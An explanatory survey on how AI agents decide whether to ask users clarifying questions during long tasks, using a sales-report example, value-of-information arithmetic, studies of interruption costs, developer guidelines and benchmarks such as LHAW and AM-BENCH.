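# Clarifying questions and user interruptions in long AI agent tasks: when agents should ask, and how well they do it

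## What clarification and interruption mean in agent tasks

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a file system, a web browser or an email account, that it uses to carry out a task step by step. People describe tasks in ordinary language and usually leave something out. The agent can then ask the user an explicit question, which researchers call a clarification request, or continue without the answer. Users may also contact the agent when they change their minds, remember a detail halfway through, or find a mistake in the finished work. These exchanges matter most in long-horizon tasks. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines these as tasks of dozens to hundreds of sequential actions, during which the agent can reach a person but doing so has drawbacks.

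An office agent might be told to "prepare the Q1 sales report and send it to the team". The instruction probably seems clear to the person who wrote it, but Q1 could mean January to March or, if the company's fiscal year starts in July, July to September. The sales figures may be in both the accounting system and a spreadsheet exported last month, and the two may disagree. "The team" could mean the sales staff or the managers, and the agent could send the report by email or chat.

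For each of these gaps the agent has four options. It can ask the user. It can look for the answer itself, for instance in last year's report in the shared folder, which may show which quarter the company uses and takes one or two actions to open and none of the user's time. It can state an assumption and continue, for instance by writing "figures cover July to September" at the top of the report, which lets the user catch a mistake, but only after the work is done. Or it can guess silently, in which case a wrong guess goes unnoticed until somebody relies on the numbers. Different gaps in the same task may need different options. The files may well show which quarter to use, but they may contain nothing about the recipients, and nobody can reliably recall a report sent to the wrong people.

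### The agent loop, the harness and the ask tool

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how a turn works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the model a prompt, a text that includes the user's instruction. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a command. If it is a tool call, the software runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model writes a message, which ends the turn and returns control to the user. The message often reports that the work is done, but it can also be a question.

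Nothing in this loop forces the agent to stop when a fact is missing, so the user gets a question only if the model writes one. The sales agent can list the folder, open a spreadsheet, add up the wrong quarter and send the result without any step returning an error.

The harness is the software around the model, such as Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code or the open-source OpenClaw. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *AM-BENCH* that the model interprets the information and proposes actions, while the harness assembles the context and manages the use of tools. (Anthropic distinguishes this agent harness from an evaluation harness, which runs and grades tests.) The harness has a good deal of influence over asking. Bolin explains that the Codex harness adds instructions about when to seek the user's permission for a command. It also shortens conversations that grow too long for the model,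 after which anything the user said early in the task reaches the model only through the shortened version.

Many harnesses also give the model an ask tool, a function it can call to question the user without ending its turn. In the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, this tool is called AskUserQuestion. According to Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, Claude writes the questions and multiple-choice answers, the application shows them to the user, and all work pauses until a reply arrives. The pause has no built-in time limit, although a developer can let the program exit and resume the saved session later. If a developer restricts the agent to a list of tools that omits this one, the agent is unable to ask.

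Permission requests go through the same channel as clarifying questions, but the harness raises them whenever the model tries to use a tool that no rule has approved in advance, such as a command that deletes files. A clarifying question depends on the model noticing that it lacks something. Permission prompts therefore offer little protection against using the wrong quarter, because reading a spreadsheet and writing a document are the sort of actions users approve in advance. Huang and colleagues count both permission requests and clarifying questions as clarification requests if the agent explicitly addresses the user or whoever controls the run. They do not count an agent checking its own work.

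Researchers who run an agent thousands of times cannot keep a person on call for every run, so many have a second language model play the user. In the test by Pu and colleagues, this simulated user has the complete task, the incomplete version the agent received, and a list of the details that differ. It answers questions about those details and tells the agent to use its own judgement on everything else. In one variant, it says it is not sure or cannot remember when the complete task does not contain the answer. A simulated user of this kind is more convenient than a real one because it replies at once, never loses patience, and has a definite answer to every question that is important in the test. Tests of this design therefore measure the value of an answer much better than the burden of getting one, which Pu and colleagues acknowledge they do not quantify.

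### What an instruction can leave open

An instruction is underspecified when information the agent needs to do what the user wants is missing or vague. An ambiguous instruction has several reasonable readings, as "Q1" does. An instruction with missing information leaves out a needed detail, such as where the sales data are. Researchers use the term differently. Pu and colleagues use "underspecification" only for missing information and treat ambiguity as a separate problem, whereas Huang and colleagues use the word for both.

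A sales report task in *AM-BENCH* shows both forms. The agent has to read a sales policy and a set of transactions, compute totals by region, and submit a summary and a Word document. The complete version identifies the authoritative source and includes a model of the submission. In the ambiguous version, the agent must work out the appropriate context from "the available task sources". The version with missing information drops the guidance about sources and about how to submit, but some of the source guidance remains because one of the tools still has "read primary data" in its name. Real instructions often leave similar clues, so an agent can sometimes inspect its environment instead of asking a question.

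An ambiguous instruction can be harder to notice than an incomplete one, because each reading is complete. An agent that takes Q1 to mean January to March, for example, sees no missing information, even if the user meant something else.

Tests also sort the gaps by the role the missing information plays in the task. Pu and colleagues examined how agents failed on 33 office tasks and settled on four kinds of gap. The third column below gives their examples, and the last column applies the four kinds to the sales report.

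| Kind | What the agent does not know | Example | In the sales report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or when the work counts as finished | "Write the summary." For whom, and how long? | One page of totals or a full workbook? |
| Constraint | The limits, dates or methods that apply | "Book a reasonable flight." On what budget? | Calendar or fiscal quarter? |
| Input | Where the data, files or systems are | "Use the latest dataset." Which one? | The accounting system or the exported spreadsheet? |
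| Context | Background such as people, jargon and house rules | "Send the report to the team." Which team? | Do returned goods count as sales? |

The categories overlap. Pu and colleagues class a period such as "Q1 2024" as a constraint, but whether a company counts in fiscal quarters is also a company convention, which would make it context. Huang and colleagues use three categories instead of four and count inputs as context. They also define constraints more narrowly, as rules about which actions the agent may take, which data it may open, and whose approval it needs. For the sales agent, an example would be a rule against opening customers' payment records. A finding about "constraints" from one of these tests may not apply to the other.

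### Questions, interruptions and corrections

When an agent asks a clarifying question, it chooses when to ask and what to ask about, and it can delay any action that depends on the answer. The hard part is noticing that information is missing and judging whether it is worth the user's attention.

An interruption is a user message that arrives before the agent has finished and that changes, extends or stops the task. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta et al., 2026) gives a typical example: "By the way, I should have mentioned: the target format is CSV, not JSON." The user chooses when to interrupt, and the agent must work out which of its earlier steps are still valid. If the user of the sales agent writes "leave out the returns" after the agent has computed the totals, the agent must redo the totals and anything built on them, but it can keep the list of recipients. An interruption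 can also be a response to the agent's own request. Anthropic describes a user who refuses Claude's request to delete some files and proposes compressing them into an archive instead. An application can also send Claude an entirely new instruction in place of the pending step.

A correction after delivery comes once the agent has presented its work as done. In Bolin's example, Codex reports that it has added a diagram and the user replies, "That's not bad, but the diagram is missing the bike shed." In Codex, such a message opens a new turn, and the harness includes the earlier messages and tool calls so the model can see what it did before. The agent has to fix the error without damaging the parts that were right. It may be unable to reverse some effects. For example, if the sales report covered the wrong quarter and has already been emailed, correcting the file does not undo the email.

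### Why length raises the stakes

A wrong assumption does more damage when more work depends on it. In Gulati and colleagues' quarterly report example, an agent spends 30 actions building the wrong table before it becomes clear that the user meant fiscal quarters. A question at the second step would have prevented this. In a short exchange, the user can spot a misreading in the next reply and correct it, but in a long task they may not see it until the end, after the agent has used the table to make charts, the charts to write text, and the text in an email.

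But questions also cause more problems in long tasks. Pu and colleagues list three drawbacks: the question interrupts whatever the person is doing, the work waits for the reply, and too many questions reduce trust. They say an ideal agent asks when the expected value of the answer outweighs these drawbacks. The waiting can be the worst of them, because people hand over long tasks so that they can do something else. Tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout) for waiting for Claude Code*, points out that the agent does nothing while the user is away from an open question. If a user starts the sales report at six in the evening and goes home, a question about file formats can hold up the work all night. The setting that Tsukuboshi describes lets Claude Code continue after the user has left the question untouched for a chosen time. The work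 can then go on overnight, but the agent has to assume or guess the answer.

### From question answering to agent tests

Early test sets mostly ignored these downsides. AmbigQA and ClariQ, both from 2020, covered ambiguous factual questions and clarifying questions in open-ended dialogue. Pu and colleagues observe that asking has almost no downside in these settings. CAmbigNQ (2023) and CLAMBER (2024) were also limited to language tasks, in which a model had to detect an ambiguity and write a question about it. Tests of long agent work developed separately and generally supplied complete instructions, because they were meant to test whether an agent could do the job at all. Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026 combined the two approaches. NoisyToolBench (2025) gave unclear instructions to models that call tools, and UserBench (2025) simulated users who reveal their preferences gradually. In 2026,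 LHAW removed details from long office and programming tasks, AppWorld-UL added requests for approval and tasks that cannot be done, and AM-BENCH, published in October, varied the harness along with the model.

### The basic measures

Most of these tests grade the final state of the agent's environment. Anthropic explains why with the example of a flight-booking agent, which may say it has booked the flight but succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database.

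A common score is pass@3, the share of tasks on which at least one of three attempts succeeds. When instructions are unclear, an agent can score well on this measure by guessing. Suppose the sales agent does everything else correctly but chooses between the calendar and fiscal quarter at random, without asking or checking which is meant. The chance that at least one of three independent attempts is right is 1 − (1/2)³, so the agent could score 87.5% on tasks like this one. Huang and colleagues therefore also report the share of tasks on which all three attempts succeed, which would be 12.5% for this agent. They illustrate the difference with two agents that each succeed in a third of their runs. One succeeds once in three attempts on every task, so it scores 100% on pass@3 and zero on the stricter measure. The other succeeds every time on a third of the tasks and never on the rest, so it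 scores 33% on both.

The ask rate is the share of runs in which the agent asks at least one question. Pu and colleagues count the runs in which the agent calls the ask tool, so a question inside an ordinary message would not count, while Huang and colleagues search the records of each run for explicit requests. Neither method measures whether the agent asks the right questions. An agent that asks about the font in every run and never about the quarter has an ask rate of 100%. It is over-asking, because nobody needed to settle the font, and also under-asking, because the task depended on the quarter.

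To measure how much missing information lowers an agent's success rate, researchers compare runs on the incomplete task with runs on the same task with all the information in the instruction. This fully specified version serves as the upper reference. Gulati and colleagues call it the oracle, Huang and colleagues call it Full, and Pu and colleagues call it the baseline. If an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks with full instructions, 40% with a detail removed, and 60% once it can ask, then removing the detail lowered success by 40 percentage points and asking recovered half of that loss. The comparison also helps separate failures caused by unclear instructions from other failures, since an agent that can't do the task with full instructions won't succeed by asking a good question.

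## When an agent should ask: decision theory and developers' rules

A question takes up the user's time but may prevent a mistake. Decision theorists weigh the two using the value of information, which is how much learning a fact before acting is expected to improve the outcome. Ronald Howard, an American engineer, set out the theory in *Information Value Theory* (1966).

His example, put into dollars here, is a company bidding for a contract. The company does not know what the work will cost (anything from zero to $1 million) or what its cheapest rival will bid (anything from zero to $2 million), and it treats all amounts in each range as equally likely. Its best bid is $1.25 million, for an expected profit of about $281,000. Learning the cost in advance would add only about $10,000, because the company would still bid between $1 million and $1.5 million. Learning the rival's bid would double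 the expected profit, because the company could bid just below it, or stay out if that bid was too low. Information is worth something only if it could change a decision. An agent may not know which font its user prefers, but the answer is worth almost nothing if the agent would produce an acceptable report either way.

### The rule with numbers

When a request has one gap with two possible readings, an agent can use three numbers to decide whether to ask. Let p be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, L the loss from a wrong guess, and c the loss from asking, with L and c in the same unit. The expected loss is p × L if the agent guesses and c if it asks and gets a correct answer. The agent should therefore ask when p × L is greater than c, or equivalently when p is greater than c / L.

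The sales agent from the previous section has to choose between the calendar and the fiscal quarter. If its best guess has a 30% chance of being wrong and a wrong report takes 60 minutes to redo, guessing loses 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes on average. If a question takes 15 minutes, including the interruption and the wait, asking saves three minutes on average. The break-even chance of error is 15 / 60, or 25%. An agent that was 80% sure of the quarter would lose an average of 12 minutes by guessing, so it should go ahead without asking.

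Often the agent can look for the answer before asking. If a two-minute search of the shared folder settles half of such cases, and the agent asks only in the other half, it loses an average of 2 + 0.5 × 15 = 9.5 minutes, less than if it asked at once or guessed. Searching first is worthwhile whenever the search takes less time than the questions it saves, here 7.5 minutes on average. Even if one in ten of the cases that seemed settled rested on an outdated report, which would add 0.5 × 0.1 × 60 = 3 minutes to the average, the agent would still lose less time by searching first than by asking at once.

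These sums weight the user's and the agent's minutes equally, which is questionable when the agent does the rework and the user answers the question. If all 15 minutes spent on the question are the user's and all 60 minutes of rework are the agent's, asking stops being worthwhile once the user values a minute of their own time at more than 1.2 minutes of the agent's. Most people probably value it at far more than that. But a wrong report usually takes up the user's time too, because somebody has to notice the mistake and explain it.

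Several small doubts can together justify a message even if none would alone. Suppose the agent has three doubts, each with an expected loss of 10 minutes. None of them alone justifies a question that takes 15 minutes. But if most of those 15 minutes come from the interruption, and each extra question in the same message adds only three, asking all three takes 21 minutes and saves an expected 30.

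L, the loss from a wrong guess, is larger when an action is irreversible. Suppose the agent is unsure who "the team" is, and the user would give ten hours of work to undo an email to the wrong people. L is then 600 minutes, and the break-even chance of error falls from 25% to 2.5%. A guess with a 30% chance of error loses 180 minutes on average, far more than the 15 minutes lost by asking. The agent can still write the email while it waits, because only sending it depends on the answer.

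The rule works less well when people refuse to assign a finite value to a loss. If L is infinite, any nonzero chance of error justifies a question. The chance is never quite zero, so the agent would have to ask before every action that risks that loss. Harnesses do something similar when they require approval for whole categories of command.

Asking is less useful when the answers are unreliable. If one answer in ten is wrong and the agent follows it, asking about the quarter loses 15 + 0.1 × 60 = 21 minutes, which is worse than guessing. With e as the chance of a wrong answer, the agent should ask when (p − e) × L is greater than c. In the quarter example, that holds only while e is below 5%. If the user replies "I can't remember", the agent has spent time asking and still has to guess, so asking also stops being better than guessing once about one reply in six is of that kind.

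For the email, asking is still the better choice at the same 10% error rate, since it takes 15 + 0.1 × 600 = 75 minutes on average, far below 180. But 60 of those minutes come from answers that turn out to be wrong. If a two-minute check of the final recipient list caught half of these mistakes, it would save 30 minutes. A single early question is therefore a poor substitute for a confirmation immediately before the agent sends the email.

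### Turning the rule into something an agent can use

An agent has to estimate p, L and c. It also needs a set of possible questions and some idea of how the user would answer them. In *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, Rao and Daumé (2018) studied how to choose the question. They used 77,097 posts from three technical forums on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, along with the clarifying question another user asked under each post and the reply or edit that followed.

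For a new post, their system retrieves ten similar posts and treats the questions asked there as candidates. For each candidate, it multiplies the probability of each possible answer by how much more complete that answer would make the post, then adds up the results. This favours questions that the poster can answer and whose answers would help. In their example, a user needs help setting environment variables on Ubuntu. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question because the user can answer it and the answer would be useful. Asking for the make of the wifi card would not help, and a question that names one exact kernel version would probably get only a "no".

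Ten experts judged 500 posts, with two experts per post. The system's first choice matched at least one expert's pick for best question in 27.7% of cases, compared with 25.2% for a neural network of similar size that used the same information and 17.5% for a random choice. However, the ten candidates included the question that someone had actually asked, which would not be available in real use. When Rao and Daumé removed it, the differences between the neural models were no longer statistically significant. The experts rarely chose the same best question (their agreement beyond chance was 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but they agreed much more on which questions were acceptable. There may be little to gain from searching for a single best question when several would do.

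This system ranks questions without counting any cost for asking them, so it always has one to ask. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, 2025) include a cost in their formula but hold it constant, and they too focus on which question to ask. They call a task ambiguous when some solutions that satisfy the stated requirements would be rejected by the user. A good question rules out as many of the remaining solutions as possible.

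They measure a question by its expected information gain, the average fall in uncertainty after the user answers. If all the candidate solutions are equally likely and the answers divide them into shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the gain is −Σ pₖ log pₖ. With eight candidates, a yes-or-no question that splits them four and four gains one bit, while one that separates a single candidate from the other seven gains about 0.54 bits. For a given number of answers, the best question is therefore the one that splits the candidates evenly. Questions with more possible answers can gain more, but they also take more effort to answer because the user might have to read a long list of options.

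In the method's main test, the language model writes 20 candidate solutions and five questions, works out which answer each solution implies for each question, and asks the question whose answers divide the solutions most evenly. Kobalczyk and colleagues tried this on an animal guessing game and 48 programming tasks. In the programming tasks, a "question" was a test case for the user to confirm or complete, and the answer each candidate program implied was found by running it. Choosing questions this way led to better guesses and more correct programs than simply letting the model write a question. The models were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Llama 3, all from 2024 or earlier. The advantage was smaller for the stronger models, so it could be smaller still for the models of 2026.

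In the guessing game, the method did better when it treated all 20 animals as equally likely than when it used the probabilities the model assigned to them. Kobalczyk and colleagues conclude that the model favours some solutions for reasons largely unrelated to what the particular user wants. An agent that relies on its own estimate of what is typical will tend to underestimate p for users with unusual needs.

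Information gain also doesn't account for how much a wrong guess matters. Suppose the request for the sales report has eight equally likely readings, made up of two possible quarters, two ways of sending it and two fonts. Asking about any one of these halves the number of readings and so gains exactly one bit, even though a wrong quarter takes an hour to fix and a wrong font takes a minute.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the full rule, including the stakes, to language-model agents. The agent keeps a probability for each thing the user might want. From these it computes V, the expected utility of the best action it could take now. For each possible question, it updates the probabilities for each possible answer, recomputes V, and averages the results. The question's value is the increase from the current V to this average. The agent asks the question with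 the highest value net of its cost, repeats the process, and acts once no question is worth its cost. In the quarter example, V is −18 minutes before the question and 0 after it, so the question's value is 18 minutes, or 3 after subtracting its cost, the same as under the simple rule.

Dong and colleagues get the probabilities from the language model itself. They prompt it to state how likely each possibility is, then prompt it again with an imagined answer added to the conversation. They restrict the agent to questions with a fixed set of answers to keep the calculation manageable. The agent looks only one question ahead, so it can miss two questions that are worth asking together but not separately.

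They tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both released in 2025, on four tasks:

- guessing an animal from a list of 100, worth 1 point
- diagnosing one of 15 diseases from a real conversation between doctor and patient, worth 10 points
- predicting which of three flights a user would choose, given the user's five previous choices
- buying a product in a simulated web shop after the researchers had removed details such as size and colour from the request

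The rival methods asked a fixed number of questions, asked until the model reported a certain level of confidence, left the decision to the model, or never asked. Dong and colleagues report that their method equalled or beat the best of these in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they tuned the rivals but not their own method. With the same penalty per question, it asked questions for several more rounds in the medical task than an agent that stopped at a fixed level of confidence. This was intended, because a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct answer in the animal task.

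The results were less even when they varied the cost of a question for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the animal and medical tasks combined:

| Cost per question | Score of the best tuned rival | Score of the value-of-information agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 (asks until 90% confident) | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 (asks until 90% confident) | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 (always asks five questions) | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 (asks until 50% confident) | 1.38 |
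| 0.20 | 0 (never asks) | −0.96 |

At the two highest penalties for asking a question, the method lost, and at the highest it did worse than never asking. An agent with accurate probabilities should not do worse than that on average, because it asks only when it expects the benefit to exceed the penalty. Unless the result is due to chance, the model overestimated how much the answers would help. Dong and colleagues found that stated probabilities matched reality reasonably well for animals and less well for diagnoses. Overestimating the value of answers matters in long tasks, where the penalty for each question is high and asking too often does the most harm.

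None of the four tasks is long-horizon. The agent chose from questions prepared in advance, every question carried the same penalty, and the researchers told the agent how much success was worth. An agent preparing a sales report has to estimate for itself how much later work will depend on the choice of quarter. Pu and colleagues do test agents on long tasks, but they measure the value of answers and the number of questions separately and leave a combined rule to future work.

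### Asking for help to avoid a catastrophe

All of these methods need probabilities, and an agent in an unfamiliar situation may not have reliable ones. It also can't learn by trial and error if one mistake could be permanent. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies what such an agent can guarantee. In the paper's mathematical model, the agent faces a sequence of situations, and in each one it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of getting through the whole sequence. The agent never observes the probabilities. It aims to do almost as well as the mentor while asking in a smaller share of the situations as the sequence gets longer.

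They first show that this is impossible in general. For any agent that asks ever more rarely as T grows, there are environments in which the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though a perfectly safe mentor exists. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own safe action, so the mentor's advice in one region doesn't help in another. An agent that rarely asks therefore has to guess in most regions.

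For example, with 10,000 steps, 100 questions and 1,000 regions, the agent asks nothing in at least 900 regions. If it guesses wrong in half of those, it takes about 4,500 wrong actions. In the construction, each wrong action can carry an average catastrophe risk of about 1 in 4,000, which gives the agent roughly a one-in-three chance of avoiding catastrophe. With a million steps, 1,000 questions and about 32,000 regions, that chance falls to about 2%, even though each wrong action is much less dangerous.

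Plaut and colleagues then prove that success is possible under extra assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary circumstances. Formally, the class must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension with situations that are not too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how many patterns of behaviour a class can produce. Advice must also carry over between similar situations, so that reusing the mentor's action from a nearby case adds a risk of at most a constant times the distance between the two cases. The mentor must always be available and follow a fixed policy. It must also be almost always safe, because the guarantee only compares the agent with the mentor.

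Their algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. The agent asks occasionally at random, and whenever the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the agent is about to take. The random questions limit how often the agent is wrong, and the questions about unfamiliar situations limit how bad each mistake can be. As T grows, both the share of steps with a question and the extra risk compared with the mentor go to zero.

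The share of steps on which the agent asks a question can fall to zero very slowly. The bound on the number of questions grows roughly as T to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 100,000 questions in a million steps when n is 1, and about 720,000 when n is 10. Office work surely has more than ten relevant features, so the theorem gives no usable schedule for an agent like the one writing the sales report. The reason for asking still applies, though. An agent can have grounds to ask because nothing it has seen resembles the current case, even when it is confident about the answer.

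### What an interruption costs a person

The value of c has so far been an assumption. Psychologists and computer scientists have measured how interruptions affect people, but most of that work predates language-model agents and involved interruptions by other people.

Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, asked 48 people, most of them German university students, to play a human resources manager and answer emails. Everyone did three blocks of 12 emails, one of them without interruptions. In the other two, a "supervisor" contacted them by telephone or instant message about every two minutes. The supervisor asked about human resources in one block and asked unrelated questions in the other, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party of 240.

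| Average per block | No interruptions | Questions on the same subject | Questions on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the emails, excluding interruptions | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Stress, on a 20-point scale | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Effort | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

People who were interrupted finished the emails faster and made no more errors, but they wrote slightly shorter messages and reported more stress, frustration and effort. Mark and colleagues suggest that people work faster to make up for the time they expect to lose, and that this causes the strain. If that is right, a developer who measures only time or errors will underestimate the burden of questions on users. Questions on the same subject as the work were no less stressful than unrelated questions about hot dogs, so developers can't assume that an agent's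 questions are harmless because they concern the user's own project.

The study interrupted people every two minutes, far more often than most agents would, and each block lasted only about 20 minutes, so its results don't measure the effect of a single question in an afternoon. *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time*, a 2010 working paper that Robert Marsh co-wrote, reports the reverse pattern, with longer task times and no effect on stress.

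Timing seems to explain part of the disagreement. Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), in *If Not Now, When?*, divided tasks into steps, predicted how much mental effort each moment would demand, and interrupted people at different points. They measured task performance, emotional state and how people judged the source of the interruption. Timing affected people's emotional state and how favourably they saw the interrupting system. Adamczyk, Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *A Method, System, and Tools for Intelligent Interruption Management*, cite evidence that delaying an interruption until a better moment reduces its effects on time, errors and mood. Powers (2019), in *Examining the Effects of Interruptions at Different Breakpoints and Frequencies*, attributes some of the conflicting findings to when interruptions occurred.

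A user who has handed over a long task is usually busy with something else, and the agent can rarely see what. But it can leave its question where the user will find it at the next break and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. This lowers c because the user chooses when to answer and the agent wastes less time waiting. If only three of the 15 minutes in the sales example require the user's attention and the agent can do useful work during the other 12, the break-even chance of error drops from 25% to 5%. Some doubts may therefore be worth asking about only if the harness lets the agent keep working while it waits.

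### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules on these choices but give no figures for p, L or c. The companies revise their documents often, and the versions described here date from August 2025 to early 2026.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, separates simple questions from agent work. For a simple question, OpenAI wants the model to give a robust answer or a safe guess where it can, state its assumptions, and ask for clarification where appropriate. When the model is acting as an agent and the user's goals are unclear, it should lean towards caution and minimise the expected irreversible loss from a misunderstanding, which is p × L with only permanent losses counted. In September 2025 OpenAI added the idea of an agreed scope of autonomy, which settles which subgoals the model may pursue, which side effects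 are acceptable, and when it must pause for clarification or approval. The user and the agent can thus decide at the start which later doubts justify a pause.

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic says Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Anthropic warns that stopping for a person during long autonomous tasks can waste a lot of time. Claude should look for ways to avoid this, such as asking a question without stopping or making its choices visible and easy to reverse, and should keep working in the meantime. But Anthropic thinks a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a potentially destructive action.

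In the two documents, OpenAI and Anthropic agree about irreversible steps but differ more in their concerns about the rest of the task. OpenAI generally advises caution when goals are unclear, while Anthropic says more about the drawbacks of waiting and ways to avoid it.

The guidance for coding agents favours acting over asking more strongly. In its August 2025 prompting guide for GPT-5, OpenAI offers developers a sample instruction for persistent agents to keep going when uncertain, choose the most reasonable assumption, and record it for the user to see afterwards. OpenAI also recommends different thresholds for different tools, so that an agent is much quicker to check with the user before deleting a file than before searching the code. In its instructions for Codex, OpenAI forbids certain destructive commands unless the user has requested them, and requires the agent to stop and ask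 if it finds changes in the code that it did not make.

Anthropic's prompting advice for Claude includes a sample instruction to infer the most useful action when the user's intent is unclear, and to use tools to find missing details instead of guessing. The two-minute search in the worked example is one such use of tools. Another sample instruction lets Claude edit files and run tests freely, but has it ask before steps that are hard to reverse or that affect systems other people use. For larger features, Anthropic also suggests that users have Claude Code interview them first and write a specification. That puts the questions at the start, when the user is still present and can answer several together.

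Developers can choose whether to include these samples in their prompts, so two products built on the same model can behave very differently. If a developer copies only the instruction to keep going and leaves out the thresholds for risky tools, the agent will guess who should receive a message as readily as it guesses which font to use. The rules also leave the model to make the hardest estimate, which is whether a request is ambiguous, and an instruction to ask about ambiguity has no effect if the agent never notices a second reading.

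### Asking first or stating an assumption

One reason to ask first is that some information exists only in the user's head. If nobody wrote down who should receive a report, the agent can't find out by reasoning or searching, and its sense of what is typical is a poor guide to an unusual user. Its confidence is also unreliable, as Dong and colleagues found for diagnoses. Asking early takes a few minutes and can prevent a wrong assumption from affecting hours of work. Stating an assumption instead of asking protects the user only if they read it and recognise that it is wrong.

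One reason for an agent to act without asking is that most office and programming work is easy to fix. The agent does most of the rework, while answering a question falls entirely on the user. Users may not know what they want until they see a draft, so their reaction to one may be more reliable than their answer to an early question. Waiting overnight for an answer makes little sense if the agent could change its choice in a minute.

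In the sales example, the agent could start by sending a message that it will use the calendar quarter, then carry on without waiting for a reply. If the user reads the message in time, a wrong choice wastes 10 minutes instead of 60. If the chance of that is 50%, the expected loss is 0.3 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 60) = 10.5 minutes, compared with 15 for asking and waiting. Stating the assumption loses less time on average as long as the chance that the user reads it in time is above 20%. Searching the folder for two minutes first, and stating an assumption only if the search fails, reduces the average loss to 7.25 minutes.

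For the email to an uncertain team, where an uncorrected mistake wastes 600 minutes, the same message would lose about 92 minutes on average, while a question still takes 15. The assumption would be the better choice only if the user read the message in time in more than 93% of cases. People who prefer assumptions and people who prefer questions may therefore agree on the arithmetic but disagree about how often users read progress messages, how much of the rework users have to do, and how well an agent can tell which of its actions it can undo.

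## Tests that hide needed information and let the agent ask

Researchers can test whether an agent notices a gap in its instructions by taking a task it can do, removing something it needs, and giving it a simulated user to question. The data company Scale AI published two such tests in 2026, LHAW in February and HiL-Bench in April. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 78% of the incomplete tasks in one part of LHAW when it could ask questions, while the best of the four models in HiL-Bench's main experiment succeeded on 24%. Much of this difference comes from how the researchers made the gaps.

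### How LHAW removes information

Pu and colleagues built LHAW from three existing sets of agent tasks: office work at a simulated software company (TheAgentCompany), repairs to real software (SWE-Bench Pro), and tasks that combine external tools (MCP-Atlas). They kept only tasks that agents could largely do with full instructions, so that later failures would mostly reflect the missing information. For SWE-Bench Pro and MCP-Atlas, each of three reference models had to complete the task at least once in three attempts. Full success was too rare in the office tasks to apply this rule, so they kept the 13 of 33 on which the models completed at least half of the graded steps on average.

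Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, then lists the pieces of each prompt that could be removed, such as a file name, a threshold or a format. It gives each piece two scores, each of which is 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly the task goes wrong if the agent uses the wrong value, and guessability is how easily the agent could recover the right one. The priority for removal is criticality × (1 − guessability). In a payroll task, the file name "april-attendance-data.csv" scores 1 for criticality, because the wrong file produces the wrong payroll, and 0.5 for guessability, because the agent could list the folder. Its priority is therefore 0.5. The name of a file the agent has to create would get a priority of 1, because the agent could not find it by looking around.

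Next, the model rewrites the prompt without one or two of these pieces. Pu and colleagues tried deleting the detail, replacing it with vague wording, and replacing it with generic wording. For example, one office task requires a spreadsheet's header cells to be sky blue, with an exact colour code. Deletion leaves an instruction to change the background colour, while the vague version mentions "a specific shade of blue" and the generic version "an appropriate color". On 233 candidates from the office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash had a pass@3 of 30% after deletion and 19% with vague wording. Pu and colleagues suggest that agents tend to make a confident assumption about a phrase like "the file", but notice more easily when a detail is missing entirely. The final test uses deletion only, so its gaps may be easier to spot than those in a loosely worded request.

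In the last step, agents attempt each incomplete task several times with nobody to ask, and the researchers compare which graded steps each attempt passed. They sort the variants as follows:

- outcome-critical: every attempt fails
- divergent: at least one attempt succeeds, but the results differ
- benign: every attempt succeeds, so the agent can infer what is missing

If all the attempts fail in the same way, the deletion may have produced a different but complete task. For example, removing the ages from "Find me all users between the age of 18–34" leaves a clear request for all users. A language model judges these cases, and the researchers discard those that are valid new tasks.

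| Source | Outcome-critical | Divergent | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| TheAgentCompany | 40 | 30 | 15 | 85 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 31 | 34 | 35 | 100 |
| All | 121 | 94 | 70 | 285 |

Pu and colleagues chose this mix themselves. A model's overall score on the incomplete tasks depends on it, so the score doesn't measure how often a missing detail ruins a task in practice.

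In the code they released with the test, Pu and colleagues say that an ideal agent asks about outcome-critical variants and proceeds without asking on the other two kinds. That seems too strict for divergent variants, on which an agent that guesses fails in one or two of three attempts. In the earlier sales example, a question was worthwhile once the chance of a wrong guess passed 25%, so an agent that asks about a divergent variant may be right to ask.

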